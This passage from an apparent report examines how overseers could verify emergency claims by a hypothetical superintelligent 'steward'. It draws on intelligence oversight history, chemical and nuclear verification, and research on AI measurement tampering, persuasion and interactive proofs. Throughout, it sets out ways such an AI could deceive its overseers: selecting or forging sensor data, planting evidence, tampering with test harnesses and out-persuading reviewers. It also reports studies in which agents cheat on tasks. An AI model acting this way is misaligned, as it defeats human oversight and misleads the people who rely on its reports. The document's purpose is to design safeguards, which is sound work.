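A covert action is an attempt to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. The president must approve it in writing. In extraordinary circumstances, he may tell only eight legislators, known as the *Gang of Eight*: the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. They do not vote on the decision. After 180 days, the president must inform the rest of the committees or explain why he still will not.

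Inspectors general investigate their own agencies, and one audited the FBI's surveillance applications. The five-seat Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes.

| Overseer | What it may see | Whom it may tell | Experts it may bring | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Most secret programmes, if agencies report them | Other legislators, under strict rules; the public only after a vote, which the president can contest | Their own cleared staff | Nothing directly, but Congress can refuse money |
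| Gang of Eight | Covert actions too sensitive for the full committees | Usually nobody | Often none | Nothing |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records | The agency's head and Congress; the public where secrecy allows | Their own auditors and investigators | Nothing, and some agency heads can halt an inquiry if they tell Congress why |
| Oversight board | Records of counterterrorism programmes | The president, Congress and, in unclassified reports, the public | Its own staff and consultants | Nothing |

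The lack of experts matters most when a programme is technical. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a restricted briefing on a secret surveillance programme. He now had access, but he wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without consulting his staff.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

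In September 2002, while Congress was debating military action against Iraq, members of the Senate committee asked the intelligence agencies for a formal joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, called a National Intelligence Estimate. The agencies had never written one on that subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later report. They finished it on 1 October, in under three weeks.

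The intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if nobody stopped it, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The estimate's summary, *Key Judgments* (2002), also said that the agencies lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes.

Some agencies disagreed with parts of it. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear weapons programme, and considered reports that it had sought uranium in Africa highly dubious. Most agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, but the Energy Department, which employed the government's enrichment experts, thought they were probably for something else. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was building small drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents.

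The public version came out three days later. *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, another chapter of the Senate report, describes the public version's key judgments as almost identical to the classified ones, but some of the differences mattered. The classified summary opened with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, whereas the public paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), dropped "We judge that" and presented the judgment as fact. The public paper mentioned that some specialists doubted the tubes were for enrichment, but it did not identify those specialists.

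Members of Congress could read the full estimate in secure rooms before they voted on 10 and 11 October. In 2004 the Washington Post reported that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary. That count came from congressional aides who guarded the document, and it may be too low. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee, read the estimate and voted against the war. He later wrote that George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, conceded under his questioning that nobody working for the United States inside Iraq had verified the estimate's contents.

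United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in late November, after the vote. By March 2003 the nuclear inspectors had found no sign of a revived weapons programme. They concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets and that documents describing a uranium deal with Niger were forgeries. The other inspectors found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and a few empty chemical warheads, but no stockpiles, and American-led teams found none after the invasion.

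In July 2004 the Senate committee concluded that most of the major key judgments were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. It blamed "group think", which had led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as proof. The analysts had also based new assessments on older ones without accounting for the uncertainty in the older ones.

Legislators might have caught the error in the nuclear claim if they had done their reading, because the document contained the best objections to it. But the agencies broadly agreed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and they were wrong. Their claim about mobile biological laboratories relied heavily on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him, and the CIA did not question him itself until 2004. To catch that error, even a careful reader in a secure room would have needed access to Curveball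 or to someone who had tested his story.

A steward could cause the same problem by giving overseers a well-written summary of evidence that nobody else had checked. The summary might not even include dissents, since the dissents in the 2002 estimate came from rival agencies whose staff had studied the same evidence and could put their disagreement in writing.

### Secrets nobody knows to ask about

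Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, classifies secrets by how much outsiders know about their existence. Photographs of prisoner abuse are a shallow secret if outsiders know that an agency is withholding them, and a deep secret if a small group of similar officials also hides the fact that they exist. Many secrets fall in between, depending on how many and what sorts of people know, how much they know and when they learn it.

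Checks that begin with a request don't work on deep secrets, because people can't ask for a record they have never heard of or sue over a programme they don't suspect exists. Pozen would therefore require officials to disclose their general policies without the operational details. For example, they might have to report that they had stopped applying a treaty to some conflict. They could still conceal this, but they would be breaking the law. He also wants a more varied group of people to know each secret, and thinks the simplest and most important reform would be to let cleared staff into Gang of Eight briefings.

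The steward could not keep its emergency claim a deep secret from the verifier, because it has to make the claim to get the power. But it could hide how many groups it had examined, or that it had considered and rejected a milder measure. If the steward had to log every search and every option, even in sealed entries, overseers would at least know that there was something to ask for.

One reply to Pozen is that deep secrecy sometimes protects people. A published list of the kinds of threat the steward monitors would show plotters which kinds it had missed. Pozen partly accepts this. He finds deep secrecy less objectionable in a crisis if the policy is narrow and officials later disclose it as fully and quickly as they can. When the public cannot know, he would have the executive tell another branch of government, which would avoid much of the danger.

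The Iraq estimate suggests a different objection, which is that overseers also need time to read and some reason to bother. Pozen lists the holes in the weapons evidence among the things the Bush administration never told most members of Congress. This seems slightly unfair, because some of those holes were in the estimate, which members could have read. The estimate was a shallow secret, and most legislators apparently still did not open it.

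### Whether oversight depends on leaks

Sagar (2013) argues in *Secrets and Leaks* that lawmakers and judges lack the information to oversee the executive and cannot easily tell how much harm a disclosure would do, so in practice they defer to the executive. The public cannot easily check these overseers, because they also work in secret. In the article *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, Sagar writes that democracies rely instead on "circumvention", in which insiders bypass official channels and tell the press.

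The public learned of the programme that had troubled Rockefeller from the New York Times, more than two years after his letter. In January 2014 the oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. This is a rare example of an outside body reading the secret evidence and telling the public that officials' claims for a programme were weak, but the board did so only after Edward Snowden, a contractor, had leaked the programme's existence.

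Sagar's argument has limits. The inspector general found the errors in the FBI's files without a leak. Pozen considers leaks too unreliable, partial, late and destructive to replace formal disclosure. Sagar himself sees a dilemma, because leaks can police the executive effectively but are usually illegal. In the *Yale Law Journal*, Deeks (2020) argues that officials benefit from having to give reasons even in secret, partly because future administrations may read those reasons. So oversight may do some good even when overseers cannot uncover everything.

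Leaks would be even less dependable against a steward. Snowden could leak because the NSA needed people to run its systems. If the steward does all the searching and reasoning itself, there may be no employee who knows enough to tell a newspaper that the evidence for an emergency is weak.

### The overseers in 2025 and 2026

President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Who watches the watchdogs?* that by June 2026 Trump had fired nearly 20, and his administration had put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates them. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the January dismissals had broken a law requiring notice and reasons, but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued.

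Trump also removed the oversight board's Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one member on a board that needs three to act. Its staff still published a report in April 2026 on Section 702, the programme for collecting foreigners' messages. They found that FBI searches for Americans' information fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and that 98.5% complied with the rules. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a blog post that favours the programme, notes that secrecy rules made one part of the report hard to follow.

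Two of the fired members are challenging their removal. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains that the justices left a possible exception for bodies that exercise no executive power. Mathur-Ashton's *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (2026) reports that in November the board members' lawyer told an appeals court that Congress had meant to keep the board independent. If the exception protects them, the reason will probably be that the board only advises. Members of a board that could halt a programme might be easier to fire. People writing a steward's rules should not make overseers give up power in exchange for protection from dismissal, and should give the steward no part in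 choosing or removing them.

An intelligence employee who filed a whistleblower complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, needed instructions from Gabbard's own office on handling the secret material before taking the complaint to Congress. The complaint, filed in May 2025, alleged among other things that officials had restricted a report for political reasons. The acting inspector general found that allegation not credible and could not assess a second one, but the law still allowed the employee to go to Congress. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that the inspector general's office asked for the instructions at least monthly. The Gang of Eight gained access to the complaint in February 2026, at about the time the Wall Street Journal revealed that it existed.

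Gabbard's office denied the allegations and blamed the delay on a legal review and a government shutdown, according to Associated Press' *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* (2026). Its account may be true, and the complaint may have had little in it. But Senator Mark Warner, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, said he could not judge the complaint's credibility because so much of it was blacked out (CBS News, *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*). The inspector general who delivered the complaint was a former Gabbard aide.

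Overseers also need analysts who are willing to put awkward conclusions in writing. The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say* quotes Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, as seeing evidence that some analysts now hesitate to write about controversial topics. Himes is a political opponent of the administration, but if he is right, a future estimate might contain fewer dissents than the one in 2002.

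### Powers that would help against a steward

The American overseers mostly receive notice of what the executive is doing, and they cannot veto it. A steward's rules could instead require overseers to approve any suspension before it begins. The overseers would then need a way to tell a good claim from a bad one.

Unannounced inspections would help, but less than they do against people, because a superintelligence could alter its files in seconds. The Senate committee learned the risk of relying on an agency's own copies when it investigated the CIA's treatment of prisoners. Its staff read millions of pages on computers the CIA had set up, and in 2014 Dianne Feinstein, then the committee's chair, said that CIA personnel had twice removed documents after making them available, about 920 in all. Inspectors should also be free to visit people and places outside the steward's systems. In the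 pathogen case, they could question the informant, which the CIA could not do with Curveball.

Legislators and inspectors would need technical staff who do not work for the steward. With a biologist and a statistician, a legislator in Rockefeller's position could at least find out which parts of the claim his own experts could not follow. Legislators and inspectors should choose these people before any emergency, because granting a clearance can take months. The steward should have no say in who gets one. In March 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents national security whistleblowers. A judge restored it in December, and the government appealed, according to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*.

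The Gabbard complaint shows why insiders need a way to report that does not pass through the office they are complaining about. With a steward, some insiders might be other AI systems. For instance, a smaller system that the steward uses to sort shipping records might find that the fermentation tank went to a brewery. It should be able to send this result straight to the overseers, who would keep a copy in case the steward later altered or replaced the original. The overseers should treat such a report as a lead to investigate, because the smaller system could also be wrong, or the steward could have arranged for it to agree.

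Overseers should also have the right to tell the public that a claim is unsupported, even when they cannot explain why. In 2002 senators who had read the dissents could vote no, but secrecy rules stopped them from telling voters which agencies disagreed and on what grounds. A statement that the overseers had read the evidence and found it inadequate would reveal much less than the evidence itself. If the suspected group were real, the statement could still warn it that the steward was looking for it, or reassure it that the steward knew very little. If the overseers refused the request, they could wait a few days while police made ordinary inquiries before publishing their verdict, but if the steward went ahead without them, they should publish it at once.

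## Physical evidence that others can measure

Someone has to inspect the flat to establish whether there is a pathogen in it. Overseers who read the steward's files can check whether the documents agree with one another, but even a valid argument based on those documents may start from forged invoices.

Checking physical evidence may not help much if the steward runs the sensors. It could alter the readings or report only those that support its claim. Suppose a city has 1,000 air samplers, each with a 1% chance of a false positive on any day. On a day with no pathogen, about ten samplers will still give a positive reading. The steward could submit one of those readings, unaltered, without mentioning the roughly 990 negative readings.

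### What each part of the claim should leave behind

Before anyone measures anything, the verifier can ask what each of the claim's five parts would leave in the world if it were true.

| Part of the claim | Trace it should leave | What the trace would not settle |
|---|---|---|
| The threat exists | A living culture in the flat, and genetic material in its dust and drains | Whose culture it is and what they want it for |
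| Its size | The amount the group has grown, and how well it survives in air and infects cells | How it would spread among people |
| How soon it strikes | A finished batch, a working sprayer, tickets for a particular day | Whether the group will go through with it |
| The suspension would avert it | People and materials still inside the city | Whether searches would find them in time |
| Nothing milder would | Records of how earlier warrants and arrests turned out | Whether this case would go the same way |

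Missing traces can also count against the claim. If the steward says the group has grown several litres of culture, but the flat's deliveries and rubbish show no sign of nutrients to feed it, part of the claim is probably wrong.

Governments have had to solve a version of this problem because states that suspect each other of building or testing weapons don't accept readings from each other's instruments.

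### Splitting samples among laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons checks compliance with the treaty that bans such weapons. Its inspectors divide each sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, use two for on-site tests and keep five in case they need outside analysis. If they do, they send portions to at least two independent laboratories. The main instrument separates a mixture into its components and records their masses, which chemists compare with a database of about 5,000 chemicals.

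Inspectors maintain a *chain of custody* from the site to the laboratory, a record of who held each sample and when, backed by seals. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* lists maintaining this record among the skills that laboratories must demonstrate in regular proficiency tests. Science & Technology Review (2003) described tests in which other approved laboratories prepared very dilute samples, added chemicals to confuse the analysis, and graded the answers. In March, OPCW (2026) published a list of 29 approved laboratories, with an annex of their test ratings.

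A presentation by Atas shows that the organisation takes two more precautions. It gives the samples new codes before sending them out, and it includes a control sample, whose contents it already knows, and a blank, which should contain nothing of interest. A laboratory that contaminates its samples will probably find something in the blank.

These precautions protect a sample only after it has been collected. If someone poured a nerve agent on the ground the night before, all eight portions would contain it and every honest laboratory would report it. OPCW also warns of false positives, of chemicals missing from the database, and of companies that restrict the analysis to protect trade secrets. The gap in the database would matter most for an engineered pathogen, which nobody would have catalogued.

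The system had a public test in 2018, after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain asked the OPCW for help identifying the poison. Four designated laboratories analysed the samples, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), and the organisation sent its report to Britain and, at Britain's request, to every other member state.

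Two days after the report, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said he had confidential information that a Swiss laboratory had found a different substance, BZ, which he suggested might be in American or British arsenals. The organisation's head replied that the control sample, which its own laboratory had prepared, contained a precursor of BZ (RFE/RL reported both statements). In his closing statement, reproduced in Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018), he added that the laboratories had confirmed the poison's identity and found no other chemical.

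The control samples, included to catch errors, had supplied material for a misleading claim, because their results look like findings to anyone who does not know the codes. Inspectors checking the steward should give several outsiders a sealed list of the control samples before the analysis starts. Then, if someone leaked half the results, nobody would have to take the inspectors' word for which samples were controls.

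### Sending the same readings to many governments

The CTBTO, the body that prepares for the nuclear test-ban treaty, runs a worldwide monitoring network. Its stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive material. CTBTO (2026) counts 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. Member states receive the data, so a government that wanted to invent or conceal an explosion would have to change copies that other governments already hold.

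In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. One of them, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 about 450 miles away, at the Lop Nur test site. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. Another official, Thomas DiNanno, said China had used "decoupling", a way of muffling an underground blast. China denied the accusation, NDTV reported.

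The CTBTO replied that its network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, so the data alone could not show what had caused them. Yeaw had described a single explosion, but the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart. This counts slightly against his account, though location estimates for such faint signals may be poor. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists the possibilities: an explosion too small for the network, one that its analysts missed, or no event at all.

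The treaty has procedures for resolving such disputes, but nobody can use them until it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications. A steward's rules should therefore give inspectors the right of entry long before the steward claims an emergency.

The case also shows why a negative result can be very weak evidence. Suppose two air tests are each 100 times more likely to be positive if the pathogen is present than if it is absent, but one detects it 90% of the time and the other only 10%. A positive result is equally strong evidence from either. If the steward's claim has raised the probability of a plot to 8.7%, as in the earlier example, a negative result from the sensitive test lowers it to about 1%, but one from the insensitive test lowers it only to 7.9%. A dishonest steward therefore has an incentive to describe a threat just too faint for anyone else's instruments to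 detect, because a negative result would then barely count against the claim.

The steward might also be right that a faint signal contains more than human analysts can find in it. The verifier could test this by mixing the disputed recording with old ones whose causes the verifier knows but the steward doesn't, and asking the steward to classify them all. If it couldn't distinguish quarry blasts from earthquakes at that magnitude, the verifier could ignore its confidence about the disputed recording.

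### Matching an object without seeing its design

The access gap is extreme in nuclear disarmament. Inspectors need to know that an object awaiting dismantlement is a warhead, but its owner will not let them see how it works. Earlier proposals placed an *information barrier*, such as a computer that displays only "pass" or "fail", between the detector and the inspector. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston object that such barriers are hard to certify and authenticate, because the owner must be sure that the device leaks no secrets and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged it.

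*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) describes an alternative that compares the object with a reference warhead both sides accept as genuine. It works roughly like an X-ray. A source sends neutrons through the object towards an array of detectors, and fewer reach the detectors behind its denser parts.

Before the inspection, the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that adding the neutrons that pass through a genuine warhead gives the same total everywhere, for example 5,000. If 1,800 neutrons should reach one detector, the owner loads it with 3,200. After the exposure, every detector reads about 5,000 and the inspector sees a featureless image. If someone has removed material from the warhead, the totals differ from 5,000 and a pattern appears in the image.

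The owner could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner must prepare two supposedly identical detector arrays, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the reference warhead and which on the test object. A doctored array has a one in two chance of being used on the genuine warhead, where it would produce a visible pattern. A cheat has a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected through five rounds. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

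There is less evidence that this works than there is for the other two systems. The 2014 paper relied on calculations, which showed that the method could detect missing material while revealing nothing else. Sandia National Laboratories explored the protocol in a tabletop exercise that September, and Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* describes a later experiment in which Sébastien Philippe and colleagues used the method to compare physical objects. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace the underlying idea to cryptography work in the 1980s on proofs that reveal nothing except that a claim is true.

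A similar method might help if the steward refused to release the pathogen's genome. Laboratories could compare the culture from the flat with a known dangerous strain and report only whether the two match. But a newly engineered organism may have no known strain to match. If the steward also supplied the reference strain, a match would show only that two things the steward had provided were alike.

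### When the claimant can change the instruments

All three systems assume that the suspected party cannot secretly control everyone's equipment, but a superintelligence might be able to. In *measurement tampering*, an AI manipulates several measurements to make it look as though it has succeeded when it hasn't. The steward would instead want the instruments to show a disaster.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four sets of examples for testing whether software can spot measurement tampering. The simplest set consists of short programs about a diamond in a vault. A protector and a robber each take several actions, and then three checks measure the shine and hardness of the vault's contents and print a description of them. All three checks pass both in genuine cases, where the diamond is still there, and in fake ones, where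 the robber has taken it and a hard rock and some altered code produce the passing results.

The detector is a language model that reads each program and learns to predict the results of the checks. The overseers know that the results are truthful for a set of easy programs. The detector also learns from the results for harder programs, without anyone telling it which are fake. The researchers then score it by how often it ranks a randomly chosen genuine case above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing would score 50%, and a perfect detector would score 100%.

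One of the more successful methods uses failed attempts at tampering. If the shine check passes but the hardness check fails, someone may have fooled only the shine check. A detector that learns to recognise these failed attempts may also recognise successful ones. This method and several others clearly beat simple baselines on the diamond programs, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers. Some also did fairly well on stories about an AI that must earn a set profit and sometimes forges the bank's website instead. None of the methods beat the simple baselines on programs that passed their tests but might still be wrong.

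The last result may understate how well the methods work, because those examples contained no telltale failures. But a superintelligence might not leave any telltale failures either. Roger and colleagues also did not test their detectors against an AI that was trying to evade them. A commenter on *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the forum post about the work, argued that people cannot build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI to do. A pathogen in a flat seems easier to measure in several independent ways than most things, but a plan to release it does not.

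Later detectors have improved unevenly. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested methods that look for unusual patterns inside models trained to answer some users correctly and others by a faulty rule. The best method worked well on one model and much less well on another, and no method worked across all models and tasks. Some earlier results on this kind of test may also overstate how well detectors work. When the researchers replaced the two original user names with 32, detection got worse or failed to improve on every task but one, probably because the detectors had been responding to the name.

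*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell from transcripts of other AI systems' work whether those systems had cheated. The best model rated a cheating transcript as more likely to involve cheating than a clean one about 96% of the time. Four of the models identified direct tampering with grading code with 98% to 100% accuracy, but were only 54% to 72% accurate on interference with the surrounding system, such as changing the settings of the software that runs the tests. There were at most 43 examples of such interference. The four strongest models with full results were also 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long tasks in which the AI used tools. Such a detector relies only on the transcript, so it would miss a steward's tampering with a sensor if the transcript contained no trace of it.

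Present-day AI agents give some reason to worry that a steward might tamper with its sensors. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task and found that nine agents cheated at rates from 11% to 78%. They caution that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds that when agents modify the software around them, later versions inherit the changes, so tampering can accumulate. A steward that maintains a city's sensors for years would have many chances to make such changes, and the verifier should not rely on a detector to find them all.

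### Testing the flat

It would be better to use instruments that the steward neither built nor controls. Some could be deliberately old-fashioned. A technician can grow bacteria on a dish and examine them under a microscope with no network connection, and the supplies can come from a stock that inspectors sealed before the claim. With an ordinary warrant for the one flat, a test could go like this:

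1. The steward writes down the address, the organism, which rooms should contain it, and which results would make it withdraw the claim. Several outsiders receive sealed copies.
2. Inspectors choose some comparable flats by lot and take samples outside all of them, from drains or the air, so as not to alert the group. They enter the suspected flat only if they need to.
3. They divide and seal each sample, log every handover and keep a portion for the residents' cleared advocate.
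4. A public draw selects the laboratories, which receive coded samples mixed with blanks and controls.
5. The inspectors open the codes and the steward's predictions together.

Recording the predictions first stops the steward from reinterpreting a disappointing result. If the swabs turn up only yeast, it cannot claim to have expected yeast. The outsiders must also count the sealed predictions, because the steward could otherwise seal twenty, each naming a different flat, and open only the one that came true. If a prediction is too sensitive to share, the steward can give the outsiders a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that would no longer match if anyone changed a word.

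Choosing laboratories by lot after the steward makes its claim makes it harder to corrupt the right ones in advance. If the steward had secretly compromised three of 29 laboratories, the chance that a draw of two would pick only compromised ones is less than 1%. If it had compromised ten, the chance would be about 11%. If all 29 ran the same compromised software, drawing lots would not help.

The advocate could arrange his own test of his portion, and a result of brewer's yeast would help the woman with the fermentation tank more than any argument about her invoices.

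But none of these steps would expose a steward that had planted a real culture in the flat. Its predictions would come true because it had arranged the evidence. In the earlier example, a positive air sample raised the probability of a real plot to 90%. If there is even a 1 in 10,000 chance in a given month that the steward would invent a plot and plant a culture to match, that probability falls to about 46%. The police would still need to remove the culture, but its presence would be poor grounds for searching the whole city.

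If a university had been freezing sewage from that district every week, technicians could check whether the organism had appeared in the samples when the steward says the group began growing it. A steward that invented the plot yesterday could not easily add genetic material to samples frozen last month. It could have started the deception months ago, but that would have given other people more chances to notice something.

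### What nobody can measure

Physical evidence shows intent only indirectly. The same culture could belong to someone planning an attack or to someone trying to make a vaccine at home. Laboratories could identify the poison used in Salisbury, but their tests could not show who had used it or why. Finding a sprayer and a train ticket would make a planned attack more likely, but the steward could have ordered both in the group's name.

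No one can measure a release that has not happened. But laboratories can test whether the organism infects cells and whether the sprayer works, and the steward can predict smaller events that should come first, such as a delivery on Tuesday or a visit to the station on Wednesday. If those events happened and the steward could not have caused them, its warning about Friday would deserve more weight. Waiting for them would use up time the city might not have, as would waiting to confirm a warning of nuclear attack.

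To test the claim that nothing milder would work, police could use an ordinary warrant at the flat and see whether they caught the group. If they failed, they would know the milder measure was not enough, but they might also have warned the group.

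## Checking an argument too hard to follow whole

Suppose the laboratories do find a dangerous culture in the flat. The steward must still show that the group means to release it, that the release is days away and that closing the city would stop it. Its case is a chain of 300 inferences from messages, purchases and journeys, which the verifier cannot follow in the three days he has. But he can question the steward about it, and he may well feel convinced by the end.

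### What it is worth to be convinced

Feeling convinced would give him very little evidence that the argument is sound, because today's AI systems already persuade people better than human experts do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, typically spent about 14 minutes in a text conversation with a person or an AI system arguing for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

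| Persuader | Preparation | Rise in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI systems | An instruction to persuade with information | About 13 |

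The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but it made no statistically clear difference.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

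Speed seems to explain most of the AI systems' lead. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the systems to roughly the debaters' reply length and pace, they did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 without them. Across all the groups, those who made more claims changed more minds.

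The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false (a correlation of 0.05).

The participants were paid volunteers discussing politics, where there is often no right answer, and nobody had asked them to check anything, so a judge would probably be harder to fool. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but that is too slow to help a verifier who has three days.

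The verifier's being convinced is weak evidence if the steward could convince him almost as easily of a false threat. Suppose the steward could convince him 90% of the time if the threat were real and 80% of the time if it were not. His being convinced would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.125, which would raise the 8.7% probability from the earlier example to only 9.7%. The verifier could limit the steward to short, slow replies, as the researchers did. That would help, but the AI in the experiment was still as persuasive as coached debating champions under those limits, and a superintelligence might choose its fifty words far better.

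### Small tests that a false claim would fail

Computer scientists have also studied *interactive proofs*, in which a weak verifier asks an arbitrarily clever claimant (the *prover*) for small pieces of evidence that he can check himself. He does not have to trust the prover or follow its whole argument, but he needs tests that a false claim has a known chance of failing, whatever the prover answers.

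*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies this idea to a person questioning a language model. In its main example, an AI proposes a conference timetable and claims that it has no clashes. Before the conversation begins, the organiser lists everything the timetable must satisfy, for instance that Lee's two talks do not overlap, so nothing the AI says can change what he checks. He then picks a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records.

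Suppose there are 20 requirements and the timetable breaks one of them. Each random check misses the broken one 19 times out of 20, so:

chance that the false claim passes n checks = (19/20)ⁿ

This first falls below 5% after 59 checks. But if the organiser wrongly fails a sound item 1% of the time, a perfect timetable has only about a 55% chance (0.99⁵⁹) of passing all 59. Each additional check makes the procedure less likely to accept a flawed timetable but more likely to reject a perfect one.

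In this case the organiser would do better to check all 20 requirements once. He would be sure to check the broken one, and a perfect timetable would pass about 82% of the time. When a false claim breaks only one item, random draws need about three times as many checks as there are items on the list. They save work only when the list is long and a false claim would break a large share of it.

| Share of the requirements that a false claim breaks | Checks needed to cut false acceptance to 5% | Chance that a true claim survives them |
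|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5% |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 in 5 | 14 | 87% |
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 95% |

For some mathematical claims, one random test can expose an error anywhere in the answer. Suppose an AI multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and says that the product is C. If each table has 1,000 rows and columns, redoing the work would take about a billion small multiplications. In a shortcut Rusins Freivalds published in 1977, the verifier makes a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies B by the list and A by the result, and separately multiplies C by the same list. This takes about three million multiplications. If C is correct, the two answers match. If even one entry of C is wrong, they differ at least half the time, because whatever the rest of the list contains, at most one of the two possible values in the position for that entry's column makes the answers match.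 Five tests, each with a new random list, leave at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing the error.

Zhang and colleagues prove two general theorems about such reviews. The first, on soundness, lets the verifier set a maximum acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, and the procedure stays within that limit whatever strategy the AI uses. Between random checks, he can also ask questions based on his own suspicions, but these count toward meeting the limit only if he can show separately how often they would catch a false claim. The second, on completeness, guarantees that a true claim will pass at least as often as the AI answers every question adequately and the verifier carries out every check correctly.

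Both theorems require the verifier to know how likely each test is to catch a false claim and how reliably he can carry it out, but neither theorem supplies these rates. He must be that reliable at every point in the conversation, even if the prover's answers are accurate but presented confusingly enough to cause mistakes. An average from previous users would not establish this. Nobody has measured these rates for people reviewing an AI's claims, and nobody could measure them against a superintelligence in advance.

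The guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed claim. If the steward could keep submitting false claims, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, it would have a better than even chance of getting one accepted within 14 attempts. So the verifier should count rejected claims and demand more checks after each rejection.

He can protect true claims with less work by having a second person recheck any item that fails. If each person wrongly fails 1% of sound items, and their mistakes are unrelated, a true claim would survive all 59 checks about 99% of the time. But the second person might occasionally clear a broken item.

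In the paper's simulations, one language model defended an answer and another challenged it. No people took part, and the models did not follow the procedure in the theorems. On 198 hard science questions, the researchers told the first model to defend a wrong answer. It fooled the second model 6% of the time. The rate was 9% when the researchers also told it that its challenger was a smaller model and that it should keep its defence convincing, but the difference could be due to chance.

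The same pair did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a test with harder questions, even without any instruction to deceive. The challenger accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval did not indicate that an answer was right. The challenger in a stronger pair accepted 74% of the right answers, but also 37% of the wrong ones.

### Proofs that a machine can check

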